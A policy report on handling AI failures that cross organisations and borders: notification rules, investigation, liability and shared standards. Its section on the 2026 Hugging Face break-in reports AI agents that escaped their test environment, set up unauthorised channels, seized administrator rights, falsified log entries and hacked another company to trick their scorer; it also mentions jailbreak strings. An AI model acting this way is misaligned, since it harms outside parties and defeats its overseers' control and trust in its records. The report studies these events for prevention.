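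Both sets of rules grew out of late warnings. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until almost three days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments agreed on the convention later that year. The health rules took their present form after the first outbreak of the disease SARS, which China reported to WHO in February 2003, about three months after it began.

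Despite international notification rules, governments may not hear of an emergency from the country where it began. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of the city's health commission, not from a formal notification by China. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe found radioactive ruthenium in the air. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there and no country reported one.

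In each of these cases, people outside the country found evidence that the government had not volunteered. Infected travellers cross borders, and instruments hundreds of kilometres away can detect radiation. A faulty AI model may leave no such trace. Australia depended on OpenAI's email to learn about its own website, whereas Swedish engineers could measure radiation from Chernobyl themselves. International rules for AI would therefore depend more on honest reporting or need another check, such as comparing operators' errors across countries.

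A country that has to notify others of an AI failure may not know about it. Governments usually hear about an outbreak from hospitals and about a leak from power stations. If AI providers have no duty to report faults to their own government, it may have nothing to pass on. Countries therefore need domestic reporting rules before, or alongside, an international duty to notify.

### Proposals for AI

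Nobody has the authority to declare an international AI emergency the way WHO's director-general can declare a health emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian response worker with five years' experience, raises the question of who would make that decision and who would keep governments in touch if normal communications failed. The essay suggests learning from the plans that aid agencies and health authorities prepare before disasters.

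Existing preparations may be weaker than they look. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, concluded from a 2025 roundtable in Athens that capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only", and that people detect incidents too late. The Medicare breach fits the point about late detection. The Future Society also reported disagreement over whether authorities should act as a precaution or only after harm occurs. It worked with Gomez and Machado on the escalation framework, so its conclusions and theirs are not fully independent.

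Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments draft agreements they could adopt quickly in a crisis, with limits on unacceptable risks already written in. It also recommends giving public AI safety and security institutes formal powers to respond, with triggers for using them. The British research institute argues that improvising the whole response during an AI crisis would take too long, but concedes that governments would still need the political will to use a prepared draft.

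For everyday shared failures, powers to respond would help more than draft treaties would. Chatham House's examples are AI-enabled biological weapons and autonomous military systems, where governments might have to agree on what to forbid. In the forecasting case, governments need a known contact who is allowed to share the model's version number and the vendors' names, and they have nothing to negotiate. An institute with a crisis mandate could share those details, whereas one that only gives advice might have to ask a minister first.

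Two governments can also set up their own channel. The United States announced one with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, together with a broader dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee had already drafted a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025.

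A channel between rival governments is most useful when one might mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, China could think the US government was responsible. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using an existing technical channel before any government publicly names a culprit. Governments could use the channel to exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. That would be easier if engineers on both sides had already exchanged truthful reports about minor incidents.

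Bilateral channels work less well when a failure reaches many countries. Five countries need ten channels for each to reach all the others directly, and 30 countries need 435. With one central body, 30 countries need only 30 channels, and the body can compare all the reports. But the body is a single point of failure, and countries that distrust it may tell it little. Governments could keep direct channels for sensitive matters and send the central body a short, standard notice.

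Joint exercises would test these arrangements. One exercise could start with a message sent at 2:42 am to each country's contact point, and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority to act. Another could give each of five countries the reports of four operators and see whether they discover that the operators all use the same model. Such exercises are cheap and would expose outdated telephone numbers and missing permissions. They can't show whether a government would admit to an embarrassing failure, because the failures in an exercise are invented.

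### Objections from governments

Governments may refuse to share information because doing so would reveal trade secrets, intelligence methods or a weakness that attackers could use. Attacks on the PHP flaws of October 2026, for example, began within hours of a leak. But a first warning needs few technical details, and the more sensitive ones can go to a smaller group. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests that officials should justify secrecy by naming a specific risk, and that someone should review the decision later. This would make it harder to use secrecy to hide a mistake.

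None of the proposals requires governments to let foreign officials decide what happens on their territory, which some would object to. A duty to notify leaves each country in charge of its own operators. Governments also lose some control when they don't cooperate. Britain had no say when the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from customers everywhere. A duty to consult could have given British operators time to prepare, though it would not have given Britain a veto.

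Blame is harder to deal with, because a country that gives early warning may suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. The health rules are meant to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but they did not prevent these restrictions. Likewise, if a country reported a fault in its leading AI company's model, the company could lose foreign customers, while a rival country that kept quiet about a fault would avoid that loss.

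Gomez and colleagues point to civil aviation, where international rules separate accident investigations from questions of liability. Governments could agree that an early notice about an AI failure is not an admission of fault. They could also promise to consult the reporting country before they restrict its products. Neither step would stop private customers from leaving. But staying silent is also risky, because operators in several countries may work out the cause themselves, and the provider would then have to explain both the fault and the delay.

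Countries also differ greatly in what they can do with a warning. A large country may have a response centre staffed around the clock and engineers who can test a model, while a small one may have a single official who is unavailable at night. The small country may also suffer more from the same fault if it has no substitute system. Gomez and colleagues note that a country with few resources may regard damage as permanent when a richer one would consider it repairable. If only rich countries answered question 7, they could dismiss incidents that matter a great deal elsewhere.

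The framework treats a shortage of skills or information as a reason for an alert, so a country could ask for help even if the harm stayed within its borders. Similarly, a second nuclear safety convention from 1986 lets countries request assistance through the IAEA. Neighbouring countries could share a contact point for AI incidents, staffed at all hours. Governments of countries where large providers are based could contribute engineers, since they have the best access to the people who built the models.

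## Investigating a failure when the evidence is spread across organisations

After a failure is contained, investigators have to find its cause, or the fault may come back. In a shared AI failure, the provider, vendor and operator each hold part of the evidence, and even a complete record from one of them can lead investigators to the wrong cause.

In the invented forecasting case, the operator's records show that a forecast of 9,400 megawatts was 6% too low, but not whether the model was wrong or the vendor had fed it the wrong weather data. The vendor has the data and the settings, but may not know that the model's provider changed it at 09:00. The provider knows about the change but not the actual demand.

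Investigators can test whether the update is the cause by running the vendor's data for that hour through the old and new versions of the model. If the old version returns about 10,000 and the new one 9,400, the update is the cause. This test needs something from all three parties.

### Evidence that disappears

The parties can combine their records only while all of those records still exist. If the provider deletes its records of requests after 30 days, the vendor deletes its records after 90 days and the operator after a year, an investigation that begins in the third month can't examine the provider's requests. Delays that long happen. In the case of the Medicare breach, 84 days passed before OpenAI told Australia.

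Privacy law gives companies a reason to delete records early. The EU AI Act will require providers and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty to December 2027 or later. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require forensic records to be preserved, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Without such rules, a provider can at least use its first warning to ask everyone to stop deleting records.

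Repairs can destroy evidence too. In the forecasting case, the vendors replace the six fixed copies on the third day. If they don't save the faulty version first, investigators have to rely on whatever the provider kept. Article 73 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause.

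Even a saved model may not repeat its error, because many models generate their output with some randomness. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, investigators who repeat a request 100 times have a 37% chance of never seeing it. They need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The error may also depend on which machines run the model. One of the Claude faults of 2025 affected only requests that went to the wrong servers, so repeating a request on the right servers would not have reproduced the error.

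Companies may also withhold evidence. A vendor's instructions to the model may be a trade secret, and an operator that admits its staff ignored a warning may have to pay damages. Companies often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators, so that the findings are more likely to stay out of court. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work.

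### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. At first, the two companies investigated separately. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
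|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team notices an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | – |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | – |
| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down; tests resume on 7 July | – |
| 11–16 July | Nobody notices the break-in | Staff detect the intrusion and disclose it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible |
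| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | – |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to another investigation, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of these credentials |

The credentials connected the two investigations. OpenAI's staff had saved files that the agents had stored with another company, and found the credentials in them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

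The evidence was scattered inside OpenAI as well. A team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the company reports that its incident response leaders didn't know in early July how significant the messages were. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

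Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A hospital without machines that can run such a model would have to find an outside investigator who had them.

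*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' logs on an outside service and compared them with its own platform's logs. It therefore needed evidence from a third organisation to follow an attack on its own systems.

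### What the investigators could see

OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

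| Investigators | Main evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and the agents' logs from an outside service | No access to the model or its instructions |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, staff and models, with advice from outside experts | The company was investigating itself |
| Wijk and colleagues | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI set the period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information |

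The two August reports agree that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the joint report, puts Sol's share at roughly 5%. Both reports also explain the attack as an attempt to do well in the test, but their emphasis differs. OpenAI writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

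This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both reports rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI used the outsiders' findings in its own findings. The match between the two companies' credentials is better evidence of who was responsible, because each company found them in its own investigation.

To test whether their data were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel. They had asked for more data after an earlier visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a new set of almost 1,200.

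Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the messages significantly, but they can't rule it out.

The researchers also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and others tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. The researchers checked samples by hand but expect that some errors remain.

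Outsiders could not check several important matters. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' activity inside OpenAI after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and haven't confirmed its claims. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented anyone outside the company from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

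OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. The researchers say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they chose some of their wording partly to avoid a harsh report that would discourage companies from inviting investigators.

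Other researchers have even less to work with. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) relied on published accounts because the full transcripts are sealed, and he treats those accounts as partial evidence that could be biased in either direction. Even so, Platformer points out that OpenAI published more than the law required.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately. In the United States, people who sue for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. This gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes, and victims can still claim compensation.

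Aviation investigators also have a legal right to the evidence, whereas METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely run the investigations into their own incidents, which critics see as a conflict of interest. A promise not to assign blame would not solve this, because a company could still choose what evidence to share.

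Airliners have to carry recorders that store specified data and survive a crash, but AI systems have no common equivalent. The transcripts from OpenAI didn't include times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them and check their method against 20 exact times that the company retrieved. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent could also tamper with its own record, so the record has to be stored where the agent can't reach it.

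According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts. METR also suggests that narrower investigations could come first, to establish the basic facts quickly.

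Aviation rules also set which country leads the investigation, normally the one where the accident happened. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. In the forecasting case, the harm occurs in five countries at once, and the provider and vendors may be based in others. Each country could claim the lead or leave the work to others.

Two bills in the US Congress would partly fill this gap by creating boards to investigate cyber incidents. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November 2026, would set up a board within CISA. That board would have no enforcement powers and would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create an independent five-member board with the power to demand evidence. This board would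 have to publish its findings and would run an anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

Markey's version would handle access better. But both boards would concentrate on cyber incidents, so they might not investigate an accidental error in a forecasting model. An American board also couldn't compel a Polish electricity network operator to hand over the records that show the harm.

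### How lessons reach other organisations

An investigation prevents few further failures if only the organisations involved learn from it. Many industries have an information-sharing and analysis centre, which passes warnings between companies in one sector. The electricity industry's centre could warn all its members about a faulty forecasting model, but a hospital that used the same model would not be a member and might not get the warning.

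These centres mainly deal with cyberattacks. In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and gives CISA authority in this area, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). A forecast that is 6% too low because of a faulty update is unlikely to count as a cyber threat, so the protection may not apply.

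The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to create unauthorised message channels since at least May 2026. Agents from other companies have done so too. The agreement seems well suited to sharing such observations, but it isn't publicly known whether the members did so.

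These arrangements allow organisations to share information about AI failures, but little is known about how much they do so. Neither the Forum nor the sector centres appear to publish how many warnings about such failures they pass on, or how often a warning leads someone to change a system.

Coordinated disclosure has a clearer record. Someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, and the details become public after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. OpenAI did this with the flaws its agents found in software from the company JFrog. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes list eight of them. Other users of the software could install the new version without waiting for the investigation to end.

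The number of flaws may overwhelm this process. In a May 2026 letter, members of Congress warned that AI systems can find software flaws on a scale that existing processes can't handle (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They asked the National Cyber Director to bring government and industry together to plan for this.

A flaw in an AI model is harder to disclose than an ordinary software flaw because models from several companies may share it. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that made freely available models ignore their safeguards, and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. They told the companies before publishing. Users of a flawed program can usually install the same patch, but each of these developers had to find its own fix, and people with their own copies of a model might never receive one. More companies also have to keep the flaw secret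 while they work on fixes, which makes a leak like that of the PHP flaws more likely.

### Who pays when the parties are in different countries

An investigation may show who caused a failure without settling who has to pay. Between companies, that depends largely on their contracts. Suppose each of the 20 operators in the forecasting case has to buy 600 megawatts of reserve power for the five hours from 09:00 to 14:00, at an extra €50 per megawatt-hour. Each loses €150,000, for a total of €3 million.

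Suppose also that the operators' contracts limit claims against a vendor to one year's fees (€40,000), and that each of the three vendors can recover at most €100,000 from the provider.

| Party | Final loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 operators | €2.2 million | 73% |
| Three vendors | €500,000 | 17% |
| Provider | €300,000 | 10% |

The provider made the mistake but bears the smallest share of the losses. It would still bear only €300,000 if they were ten times as large, so the contracts give it little financial reason to prevent a bigger failure.

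People without a contract have to rely on the general law. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives a patient false advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. The patient also has to find out which court can hear the case and which country's law applies. A patient who wins may still have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment if the developer keeps its money in the United States.

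The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against its importer or representative in the EU. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so the electricity networks could not use the directive to recover the cost of their reserves.

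Tran looks to other industries for ways to compensate victims across borders. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, the operator of a power station must pay for an accident even if it was not at fault. Victims claim only against that operator, so they don't have to work out whether a valve, a contractor or a technician was responsible. They normally claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and the treaties allow a limit on what it owes.

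Victims of AI failures would benefit from the same simplicity, but it is less obvious who should pay than it is for a nuclear power station, which has one licensed operator. If the law sent every claim to the AI provider, the provider would pay for a vendor's careless settings, and vendors would have less reason to be careful. If every claim went to the organisation using the system, hospitals would pay for faults they couldn't see or repair. A workable compromise might be to let victims claim from one party, which could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Recovering the money would still require the combined evidence.

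Insurance is also harder to arrange for AI failures than for nuclear accidents. Nuclear accidents seldom happen at several power stations at once, but one faulty model can lead to claims from all its users. A treaty also doesn't help against a country that hasn't joined it. The Soviet Union belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it paid no compensation to other countries.

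Vaccine compensation avoids the question of fault. In the United States, a tax on each dose finances a fund for people with certain injuries after vaccination, and they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. An AI fund could charge a small levy on the use of models. It would work best for injuries to individuals, where officials can assess each claim and the sums are limited. It would work poorly for large business losses. A fund that raised $100 million a year would need 70 years to cover the estimated $7 billion cost of Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

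A vaccine fund can also establish causation more easily. Officials know who received a dose and when, and can compare the injury with a list of known side effects. A person refused a loan may not know that the bank used AI, and no comparable list can show whether she would have got the loan if the model had been sound. Before she could make a claim, she would need the bank's records and the version of the model it used.

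Tran also raises a political objection. Governments support vaccine schemes because vaccination protects the public, but it is less clear why taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology. Paying for the fund entirely with a levy on AI companies would meet that objection, though countries would still have to agree on who collects the money and whose victims receive it. Tran doesn't propose a particular scheme and sees rivalry between countries over AI as a serious obstacle to any global one.

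## Setting shared standards without making every system alike

The provider in the invented forecasting case bears only a tenth of the losses, so it has little financial reason to prepare for a failure. Shared standards could require it to prepare, but uniformity standards, which make organisations use the same model, safeguard or supplier, could also make the next failure larger. Coordination standards settle how organisations work together: the format of their messages, how they announce a new version, whom to call and how long to keep records.

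### Working together without working alike

Coordination standards save time in an emergency because people have already agreed on the basics. If every forecast carries the model's version number in the same place, a computer can compare 20 operators' forecasts in seconds. Nobody has to search for a vendor's phone number if each vendor has published one that someone answers at night. Operators can follow these standards and still use different models.

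A standard that requires every organisation to use the same safeguard may give most of them a better one than they would have chosen, but they would all share its flaws. Suppose each of the 20 network operators runs a program that checks forecasts before use, and any such program has a 10% chance of missing a particular fault. If all 20 run the same program, there is a 10% chance that nobody notices the fault. If they run different programs that fail independently, two operators will miss it on average, but some of the others will almost certainly notice it and can warn them. The benefit would be smaller in practice if different programs tend to miss the same faults, as they may.

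The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows how organisations can share a standard without sharing every fault. Websites encrypt their traffic using a common standard, TLS, which several programs implement. Heartbleed was a mistake in one of those programs, OpenSSL. Servers that used Microsoft's implementation followed the same standard but did not have the flaw.

But coordination standards can themselves contain mistakes. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. The weakness was in the standard itself, so it affected products from many makers that had followed it correctly. A mistake in a format for fault reports would do less damage, because it might delay warnings but wouldn't change anyone's forecasts.

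Regulators can reduce the risk that a shared standard makes every system alike by requiring a result instead of a method. For example, they could require operators to detect any 5% error that lasts for a day, and let each operator decide how. Regulators would still have to check what the operators buy, because all the operators might meet the requirement with the same product.

### What a useful standard would require

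Government advice already recommends much of what a standard would need, but without numbers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from five countries, recommends releasing AI agents in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back. It doesn't say how bad a result has to be before an organisation rolls back. Deciding this is difficult in practice. At three NIST workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, which involved about 200 outside experts, participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do when they found something abnormal (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026).

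The table lists what a standard for network operators and their suppliers could require. The numbers are examples, and other sectors would need different ones.

| Requirement | What the standard could specify | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | A trial with a tenth of customers for at least a day; the release stops if the new version's average error is 2 percentage points worse than the old one's | Plant a known error in a test copy and see whether the release stops |
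| Notice of model changes | Five working days' notice, or immediate notice of an urgent fix; a version number on every forecast | Compare the notices with the provider's record of changes |
| Tested fallback | Four hours without the model every three months, including the return to normal | Watch one of these tests and measure the delay and the errors |
| Retained records | Inputs, outputs, versions and settings for six months | Pick a forecast from five months ago and ask the companies to reproduce it |
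| Notice to affected outsiders | A message within 24 hours of finding a likely effect on another organisation, even one without a contract | Send a test message to the published contact at night and time the reply |

An inspector has to test these things because a written procedure shows only what a company intends to do. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when there were so many failures. Planting an error also tests whether anyone is watching the measurements.

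To prevent tampering, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents be unable to write to their own logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. But MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents saw a conflict between keeping people's requests as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them. Companies could keep version numbers and settings for everyone, and restrict access to the text of requests until it is needed for an investigation.

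### Trying an update on two operators first

In the forecasting case, the faulty update reached all 20 operators at 09:00 UTC. If the provider had sent it to two of them and left the other 18 on the old version, only two would have needed extra reserves, even if the warning had still taken five hours. The reserves would have cost €300,000 instead of €3 million. The two operators would have been short of 1,200 megawatts in total, instead of 12,000 across all 20, and their neighbours would probably have had power to sell.

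The trial would also have given the provider a comparison group. Assume, as before, that ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 4% and a correlation of 0.3 between any two operators. The difference between the average error of the two trial operators and that of the other 18 then has a variance of:

4² × (1 − 0.3) × (1/2 + 1/18) = 6.2

The standard deviation is 2.5%, so the 6% fault is 2.4 standard deviations in any one hour. An alarm set at three standard deviations would detect it only about 28% of the time. If errors in successive hours are independent, averaging over four hours halves the standard deviation and raises the chance of detection to about 96%. Real forecast errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so the trial should last at least a day.

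The provider could find this fault faster by running both versions on the same data before the release, as investigators would afterwards. However, a new version may forecast differently because it is better, and the provider can't tell which version was right until it knows the actual demand.

Detecting other faults takes more than two operators or a longer trial. The table gives the chance that a trial with two randomly chosen operators would miss the fault.

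| Fault | Length of trial | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 6% too low everywhere | Four hours | 4% |
| Forecasts 1% too low everywhere | One day | 85% |
| A fault that affects only four of the 20 operators | Any | At least 63% |
| A large error in one forecast in 1,000 | One week | At least 71% |

A longer trial solves the second problem, since after a week the chance of missing the 1% error falls to about 1%. It doesn't help with the third, because the two operators may not be among the four that the fault affects. Choosing five operators at random would reduce the chance of missing all four to 28%. It would be better to choose them deliberately, so that they include at least one customer of each vendor, one user of a fixed copy and one network with a lot of wind power.

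The provider needs about 3,000 forecasts for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. Two operators making hourly forecasts would take 62 days to produce them, whereas 20 would take about six. To find such an error without exposing more operators to it, the provider must accept a very long trial or test the model on past data.

Some faults appear only when everyone uses the new version. A small trial puts little load on a system, so even a long trial would probably have missed the defect behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026. A provider that releases a new version gradually therefore still needs a working way to return to the old one, which it may have to use months later.

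Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent repairs. A day-long trial would have left most websites open to the PHP attacks of October 2026. A standard could allow stages of an hour or less for security fixes. Stages that short would still catch faults that appear immediately, like the one in CrowdStrike's 2024 update. After that failure, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines.

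### What existing standards and guidance cover

No existing document contains all five requirements in a form an inspector could check. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing more specific standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

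In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, together representing seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessment, monitoring, logs, suppliers' responsibilities and a plan for telling users about incidents | Common message formats, the size of trials and deadlines for notice |
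| European standards for the AI Act | Logs, robustness, human oversight and quality management | Systems that the Act does not class as high-risk |
| NIST's incident-response guide | How each organisation responds to cybersecurity incidents | Wrong outputs without an attack, until NIST adds to the guide |
| Allied guidance on AI agents | Phased release, rollback, logs and tested response plans | How several organisations should act together |
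| Allied guidance on operational technology | Continuous testing, oversight and AI in response plans | Coordination between operators that share a model |
| Japan's approach to AI incident response | Tracing a fault and stopping only the affected part; a proposal for common formats | The formats themselves |

Two companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could still be unable to read each other's fault reports, because the standard lets each organisation design its own procedures. A certificate also doesn't prove compliance with EU law. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis that found the ISO standards it examined define "AI system" differently from the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for standards to support the Act, and the delay was one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. Those standards might not help in the forecasting case, because the forecasting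 software may not count as high-risk.

NIST's current guide is written for each organisation's own response team and covers cybersecurity incidents, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). A possible second part could cover misuse and malfunction. But NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides, describes that work as focused on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". A forecasting error that costs €3 million but cuts off nobody's power might therefore receive little attention.

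NIST is also preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI. Its draft recommends dedicated lines of communication with third parties about AI risks, according to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*. This is a small but practical way to coordinate, and it is more useful in a shared failure than another internal procedure.

The two sets of allied guidance mainly help operators avoid or limit failures in their own systems. CISA warns that a model of an industrial process can drift, meaning its results gradually stop matching reality. The summary in New Zealand NCSC's *Joint Guidance* urges operators to test their models continuously. If all 20 network operators followed this advice, each might detect a fault sooner, but they would still need a way to compare results. The guidance on agents goes further, recommending that organisations share threat information and evaluation findings.

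Japan's document comes closest to a coordination standard. The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes a common data format for information about models and incidents, and a common protocol that specifies which parts to stop and how to recover. It also proposes an early-warning network in which members share only what is necessary and can correct false alarms. These are still plans, and the institute says the rules should take international coordination into account. The plans could build on a machine-readable list of an AI system's components proposed by the G7 countries. Such a list would show that two products contain the same model, but not that the model has started to behave badly.

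### Why firms prepare too little

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparedness as a public good. Each company bears the cost of slowing its development, restricting the use of its products or maintaining standby capacity, but the benefits are spread across everyone who would suffer in a failure. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the work.

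In the forecasting case, suppose that gradual release would cost the provider €100,000 a year and prevent one such failure every ten years. The provider bears only €300,000 of the €3 million loss, so it would save at most €30,000 a year. Everyone together would save up to €300,000 a year, three times the cost, but the provider would lose money by adopting gradual release.

Competition makes this worse. A vendor that pays for careful trials has to charge more, or release new features later, than a rival that doesn't. One participant in NIST's workshops said companies would build monitoring only if customers wanted it, since otherwise nobody would pay for it. Mengesha adds that companies may prefer vague plans because a published trigger for action limits their freedom to negotiate with regulators and competitors.

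### Commitments, contracts, laws and exercises

Mengesha proposes that companies and governments tell each other beforehand how they would respond to a failure. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

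In the forecasting case, the provider might state that it can restore its hosted model in two hours, and the vendors might state that they need two days to replace a fixed copy. The six operators with fixed copies would then know about the delay before anything went wrong and could keep an older version ready.

The proposal is untested. The main evidence for it comes from experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Mengesha argues that people contribute less when they doubt that others will contribute. Publishing plans could reduce that doubt. But the experiments were games about climate change, and a register of plans would not tell companies how much preparation is enough.

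Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 AI companies on commitments they had made to the White House. The companies earned only about half of the available points on average, though some may have done more than they disclosed. Mengesha suggests that companies put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had set themselves was met. Companies might then choose triggers that would almost never be met, so someone independent has to judge the plans.

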